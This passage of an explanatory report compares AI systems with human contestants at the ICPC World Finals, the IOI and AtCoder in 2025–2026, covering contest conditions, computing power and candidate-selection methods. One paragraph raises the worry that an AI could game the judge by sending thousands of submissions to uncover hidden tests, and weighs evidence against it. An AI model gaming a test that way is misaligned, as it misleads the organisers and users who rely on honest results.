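All of these techniques are standard, and the program need not be long. Most of the difficulty is recognising that a question about ducts can be turned into a search over priorities. Gemini's solution is good evidence that it could combine known methods in an unfamiliar setting. The human result is harder to interpret because only four of the 139 teams submitted anything for Problem C, and a team that spent an hour on it would have had less time for problems it was more likely to solve.

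### How the conditions compared

According to Arizona State University, Benjamin Jeter was still typing with less than two minutes left while his teammates Sahaj Rastogi and Theodore Gossett checked the work over his shoulder. The scoreboard shows the team's ninth problem accepted at minute 298. Teammates share one computer, so while one types, the others can think or work on paper but can't run a program.

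| | University teams | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Contest hall in Baku | Staff in Baku, separate AI environment | Remote |
| Computing power | One shared computer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Could run its own code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet access | No | No | Not stated |
| Submissions | 21 for 11 solved (the winners) | 20 for 12 solved | 17 for 10 solved |

Willison had asked whether the models could run their code. El-Kishky later confirmed that OpenAI's models could compile and test programs in a sandbox but had no internet access. Human teams can also test their code, but an AI system can run many tests at once without waiting for a teammate to finish typing.

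OpenAI said its system competed under the same conditions as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The company said the system received the problems in the standard PDF, had the same five-hour limit and submitted its solutions to the official ICPC judge, which assessed them in parallel with the teams'.

The ICPC gave a less sweeping description, writing that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and used a "special AI test environment added to the Local Judge". Codeforces users quoted this description in a discussion that jonathanirvings started after the two announcements.

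These accounts are compatible if OpenAI meant the judging and the ICPC meant the working environment. Judges can run an AI system's program on the same hidden tests as a student's even if the system used far more hardware to write it. But "the same conditions" is too broad a term for that. It is also unclear from the quoted passages which restrictions the ICPC lifted.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini competed remotely under ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers. One Codeforces user therefore saw its run as close to the real contest, and suspected OpenAI of choosing an easier setting to outdo its rival. There is no good evidence for that motive. It is also unclear whether the remote setting was stricter about computing power, which matters most, because neither company disclosed how much it used.

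Lin and Cheng state that the ICPC confirmed their submitted solutions as complete and accepted, but that its review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. The ICPC described OpenAI's result as achieved under its oversight, and a Codeforces user asked what that had involved. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the programs were correct, but they have mainly the companies' word that no human helped the systems while they were running.

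### The objections and the replies

Some contestants doubted that OpenAI's run was genuine. One thought the experimental model might not exist and found the order of the solutions suspicious because the system had finished Problem C before Problem L, which 138 of the 139 teams solved. Another user replied that the system could have started a separate copy on every problem at once. The order would then reflect how long each copy took, and several solutions could arrive close together, as they apparently did. This explanation is plausible. Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes, which suggests that it worked similarly.

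Another worry was that an AI system might exploit the judge. With no stated cap on submissions, a system could in principle send thousands of programs to reveal the hidden tests, then tailor answers to them. A reply in the thread pointed out that the ICPC judge reports only the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout, and not which test caused it. The low submission counts are stronger evidence against this kind of exploit, because 17 or 20 submissions spread over a whole contest would reveal little about the hidden tests.

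Those counts are also ordinary by human standards. All the teams together made 1,877 submissions for 887 solved problems, or about 2.1 per solved problem. OpenAI's system and Gemini each averaged about 1.7. Tokyo was more accurate than either, with 11 submissions for ten problems. OpenAI and Google published their systems' solutions, so other programmers can read and test them, but they can't tell from the code how many earlier versions were discarded.

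The strongest objection concerns computing power. On the technology forum Hacker News, the user amluto called the results impressive but said that the models were not competing on the same terms as the human teams. The user compared the models' computing power to giving a team a week instead of five hours. The models could also draw on a vast amount of memorised material, while a team may bring only 25 pages of notes and must copy by hand any code it wants to use.

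Others in the discussion replied that human contestants also study old problems beforehand, and that the same time limit is a fair basis for comparison. One, who had trained for months for the ICPC and solved three of 12 problems, doubted that another week would have helped. That is a reasonable argument against the idea that extra time alone would bring an ordinary programmer to gold level. It applies less to the finalists, who had the skill to solve many of these problems but ran out of time. A team like Tokyo, which solved ten, might well have gained a lot from a second computer.

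Booth (2025) reported in the Guardian article *Google hails 'profound leap' in problem-solving by its AI* that Google DeepMind compared its ICPC result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and an AI victory over a Go champion in 2016. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that claims of historic importance seemed overblown. He did see possible progress towards reliable AI-written software, because a contest program earns credit only if it works.

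The same article said that Gemini was the first AI model to win a gold medal at an international programming competition. Gemini won no medal, and OpenAI's system had already scored at gold level at the IOI. Several Hacker News users objected to this kind of wording and preferred Google DeepMind's own phrase, "gold-medal level".

Contestants also wanted to know whether the public version of GPT-5 could repeat the result. One asked whether it could really solve Problem C, and another replied that it had recently failed on a much easier Codeforces problem after more than 40 minutes. A single failure in an ordinary chat doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, since the contest system had many attempts and a stronger model to choose among them. But it does mean that a subscriber could not expect to get 11 correct answers by pasting in the problem set. The gap between the public version and the contest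 system depends on how many programs the system wrote for each problem. One Codeforces user asked for that number, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

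## Open-weight models, compute and the contests of 2026

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not say how many candidate solutions their 2025 systems wrote or how much hardware they used. The most detailed public figures come from research on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run them. Much of this research comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips these systems run on and so has a commercial interest in methods that need a lot of computation. Its researchers first brought an open-weight model to gold level on the 2025 IOI problems after the contest ended. In August 2026 they ran a stronger system during that year's IOI.

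### GenCluster

Samadi and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. None of the three other models they tried could reach gold level with 5,000 candidates per subtask, even with no limit on submissions.

The GenCluster method groups each subtask's candidate programs by behaviour, much as o1-ioi did, but adds a tournament between the groups. In each group, the program with the longest reasoning serves as the representative and plays ten matches against the representatives of randomly chosen groups. In each match, the language model reads both programs and picks the better one. The system then submits one program from each group, most wins first, starting with the hardest subtask.

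Samadi and colleagues tested several selection rules on the same pool of 5,000 candidates per subtask, each time with at most 50 submissions per problem:

| How the system chose its submissions | Score on IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest group first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
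| Tournament, longest reasoning represents each group | 446.75 |

Starting with the largest group, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. Few candidates are correct on hard subtasks, so the largest group often consists of programs that share a mistake. The tournament scored almost 150 points more than random choice, which suggests that the model could often pick the better of two programs. Long reasoning was a useful guide within a group but a poor one across the whole pool, where it can be a sign of confusion.

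The score rose from 332.27 with 50 candidates per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. The best programs in the pool improved faster than the submitted ones, so selection became harder as the pool grew. The higher score is only about eight points above the gold threshold of 438.30 and comes from a single run, so another run could miss gold.

Writing the 195,000 candidate programs for the 39 subtasks took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program. The tournament to choose among them used another 7.3 billion.

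### Using the judge's feedback

GenCluster writes all its candidates for a subtask before it submits any. Human contestants instead look at their score after each submission and decide what to fix. A second NVIDIA system, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, works more like the human contestants. Their model has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it. They call it the second open-weight model to reach gold level on the 2025 problems of the IOI, the ICPC World Finals and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has more than 20 times as many parameters.

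For the IOI problems, the system worked in rounds. In each round, the model wrote 40 candidate solutions to a subtask after reading the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions and lessons from related subtasks. It scored 439.28 within 2,000 generations, or 50 rounds, and 507.66 within 5,000. On the second problem, which requires gradually improving an approximate method, it passed 86 points after five rounds.

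The lower score is less than one point above the gold threshold, and the system may have been allowed more submissions than a contestant. It had up to 50 rounds for each subtask, while the IOI allows 50 submissions for each problem. If it submitted at least once per round, it could have made far more than 50 submissions on a problem with several subtasks. Yang and colleagues describe the method as following the official rules, but they don't give a submission count that would show whether it stayed within the IOI limit.

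The model wrote up to 1,000 candidate solutions to each of the 12 problems from the 2025 World Finals and solved ten. These included Problem C, which no university team solved, although by then Google DeepMind had published an outline of a solution. Eight of the ten needed no more than 100 submissions, but A and I needed more, so each would have added at least 2,000 minutes of penalty time, more than the winning team's total. Ten solved problems would still have earned fourth place and a gold medal, but the model was much less accurate than OpenAI's system and Gemini.

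### NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, in August, with nearly 400 participants. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score, 498.27 points, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The gold threshold was 361.12, much lower than the year before.

Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the two contest days, before the problems became public. They started from Nemotron-3-Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, which included the full reasoning as well as the finished programs. To choose that stronger model, they compared two candidates on the IOI 2025 problems, which they kept out of the training data. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, earned 66.0% of the points in a single attempt, against 55.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After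 training on GLM-5.2's reasoning, Nemotron's score rose from 45.5% to 59.4%.

The team then gave up some of that improvement for speed. It stored the model's parameters as four-bit numbers, which take less memory, and had the model predict several tokens at a time. The single-attempt score on IOI 2025 fell to 52.8%, but each chip produced 3.7 times as many tokens per second. That was probably worthwhile for a system that relies on many attempts within five hours.

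During the contest the system used a method called GenCorrect, which has five rounds of ten submissions per problem and so uses exactly the 50 that the IOI allows. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 candidates per problem. The system picked ten that differed as much as possible in their code, using a simple procedure:

1. It chose the program that looked most complete, judging by signs such as whether it compiled.
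2. It repeatedly added the program least similar to those already chosen, until it had ten.
3. It assigned every other candidate to the most similar of the ten, then submitted the most complete-looking program from each group.

GenCorrect keeps a record of the best score so far on each subtask:

best after this round = max(best before it, best score among this round's submissions)

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. One program in the first round scores 20, 0 and 0, and another scores 0, 30 and 0. The record is then 20, 30 and 0. In the next round, the model receives this record and several earlier programs with their scores, along with instructions to choose one subtask that still has points left. It can borrow from the earlier programs or start again. A new program that solves only the last subtask would bring the total to 100.

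On the 2025 problems, a version of the large model trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning averaged 304 points with one attempt and 502 after five rounds of GenCorrect. A smaller model, with three billion active parameters like Nemotron-Cascade 2, rose from 291 to 468. The smaller model's average is better evidence that a small model can reach gold level, because it covers five runs that kept to 50 submissions per problem.

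On the 2025 World Finals problems, the large model solved an average of 9.0 after the first round and only 9.6 after the second, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that because the ICPC gives no partial credit, the model gets less information from its verdicts about what to try next.

For the last round at IOI 2026, the team raised the number of candidates per problem from 200 to 1,000. It also stopped comparing code and instead tested every candidate on 100 generated inputs. A scoring script written by the model then ranked the candidates, and the system submitted the top ten.

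The system scored 535.4 points, 37 more than Xu and 174 above the gold threshold. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human score on an IOI problem set. They report that it used the contestants' submission platform and had no internet access. But the run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. As with OpenAI's run in 2025, readers have to trust the company that nobody helped the system. If the run took place away from the contest site, it would also not have met the on-site rule that the IOI's scientific committee proposed after the 2025 contest.

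After the contest, the team ran the general version of GenCorrect, without the enlarged last round, five more times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. The mean is 23 points above Xu's score, so the live result wasn't just luck. But at least one run scored below Xu, so a system of this kind could have lost to the best human on another day. The live score falls within the range of the later runs, so it gives little evidence that the enlarged last round helped.

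NVIDIA plans to release the model and the code for running it. Other researchers could then repeat the 2026 test, but they still could not check what happened during the contest.

### How much computing power the run needed

Ficek and colleagues report a peak of 760 GB300 GPUs, NVIDIA's data-centre chips, but not the total amount of computation. A rough estimate is possible from their other figures. Four rounds of 200 candidates and one of 1,000 make 1,800 per problem. On the IOI 2025 problems, the model's answers averaged 84,244 tokens before the changes made for speed. If the 2026 answers were about as long, then:

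1,800 candidates × 84,244 tokens × 6 problems ≈ 0.9 billion tokens

This total excludes the test generators and scoring scripts, which probably added little. It is about an eighth of what GenCluster used to write candidates, though it came from a much larger model. One reason for the difference is that GenCluster generated a separate pool of candidates for every subtask, while GenCorrect gave the model the whole problem and let it choose what to work on.

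The run could have used at most 7,600 GPU-hours, with all 760 GPUs running for the full ten hours of the contest. The true figure was probably far lower. At the speed measured before the contest, 736.8 tokens per second per GPU, 0.9 billion tokens would take about 340 GPU-hours.

The time limit is the most likely reason for having so many chips. At the measured speed, 760 GPUs could in theory generate a 200-candidate round for all three of a day's problems in about 90 seconds. In practice, a model must generate each answer sequentially, a few tokens at a time, so a round takes at least as long as its slowest answer. Extra chips let the system generate hundreds of answers in parallel, so five rounds fit into one afternoon.

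### Equal time and equal resources

Critics of the 2025 World Finals results objected that an equal time limit does not give AI systems and human contestants equal computing power. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their own result is not "an equal-resource comparison with human contestants".

The scores of these open-weight systems measure the model, the selection method and the hardware budget together. GenCluster gained 114 points when it had a hundred times as many candidates, with the same model and submission limit. GenCorrect added nearly 200 points to the large model's single-attempt score on IOI 2025, though part of that gain came from the judge's feedback, which human contestants also receive. Without repeated attempts, neither system would have come near the gold threshold.

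Comparing by time is still reasonable. Someone who needs a working program by the evening cares how long it takes and what it costs, but has little reason to care how many copies of a model ran in parallel. Nobody has proposed an obvious way to convert between a teenager's ten hours of thought and a few hundred GPU-hours, either. For this purpose, a price is more useful than a count of chips, and prices were available by late 2026.

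Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark from a company that tests language models, covers 18 problems from three years of the contest, including 2026. Each model works alone in a sandbox with a compiler and no internet access. It can write and run its own tests, but it leaves one final program per problem and learns no scores along the way. In that respect the test is harder than the real contest, where a contestant can combine partial scores from 50 submissions. These are some of the results as of 29 October 2026:

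| Model | Share of points | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.00% | $5.31 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% | $6.50 | 32 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | $4.35 | 17 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 68.44% | $7.67 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.56% | $0.20 | 36 minutes |
| Ember-1 | 46.33% | $24.46 | 1 hour 47 minutes |

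A "test" appears to mean one problem. If so, a set of six would cost about $32 with Gemini 4 Argon and $39 with GPT-6 Astra, at their average prices. Both models got full marks on every problem, equivalent to 600 points on IOI 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 535.4. In mid-2025, the commercial models that Huawei's researchers compared with medallists fell well short of bronze on the 2024 problems.

The 2026 problems had already been public for more than two months, so these scores are not a substitute for a live run. Vals AI states that all the models were trained before the problems came out, which would rule out memorised answers, but outsiders can't easily confirm this for closed models. The prices are what customers pay, which may be more or less than a developer spends on running the models, and they don't include the full cost of training.

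Even so, the benchmark weakens the argument that high scores depend on hundreds of chips and thousands of candidates. The open-weight systems NVIDIA tested did depend on them, but by October 2026 a single coding agent could score higher for a few dollars. Spending more didn't reliably help, since the most expensive model in the table had the lowest score.

### AtCoder and the 2026 World Finals

In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Tokyo for some of the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It solved one of the hardest problems after about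 three hours and several failed attempts. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation, but the article gives no figure for how much. The other division sets an open-ended task with no perfect answer. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's entry there in 2025, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its 2026 score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system competed against the finalists in a public exhibition match, so it received more outside scrutiny than NVIDIA's IOI run.

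Neither humans nor AI systems have results yet from the 2026 ICPC World Finals. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists the event for 4–9 April 2027.
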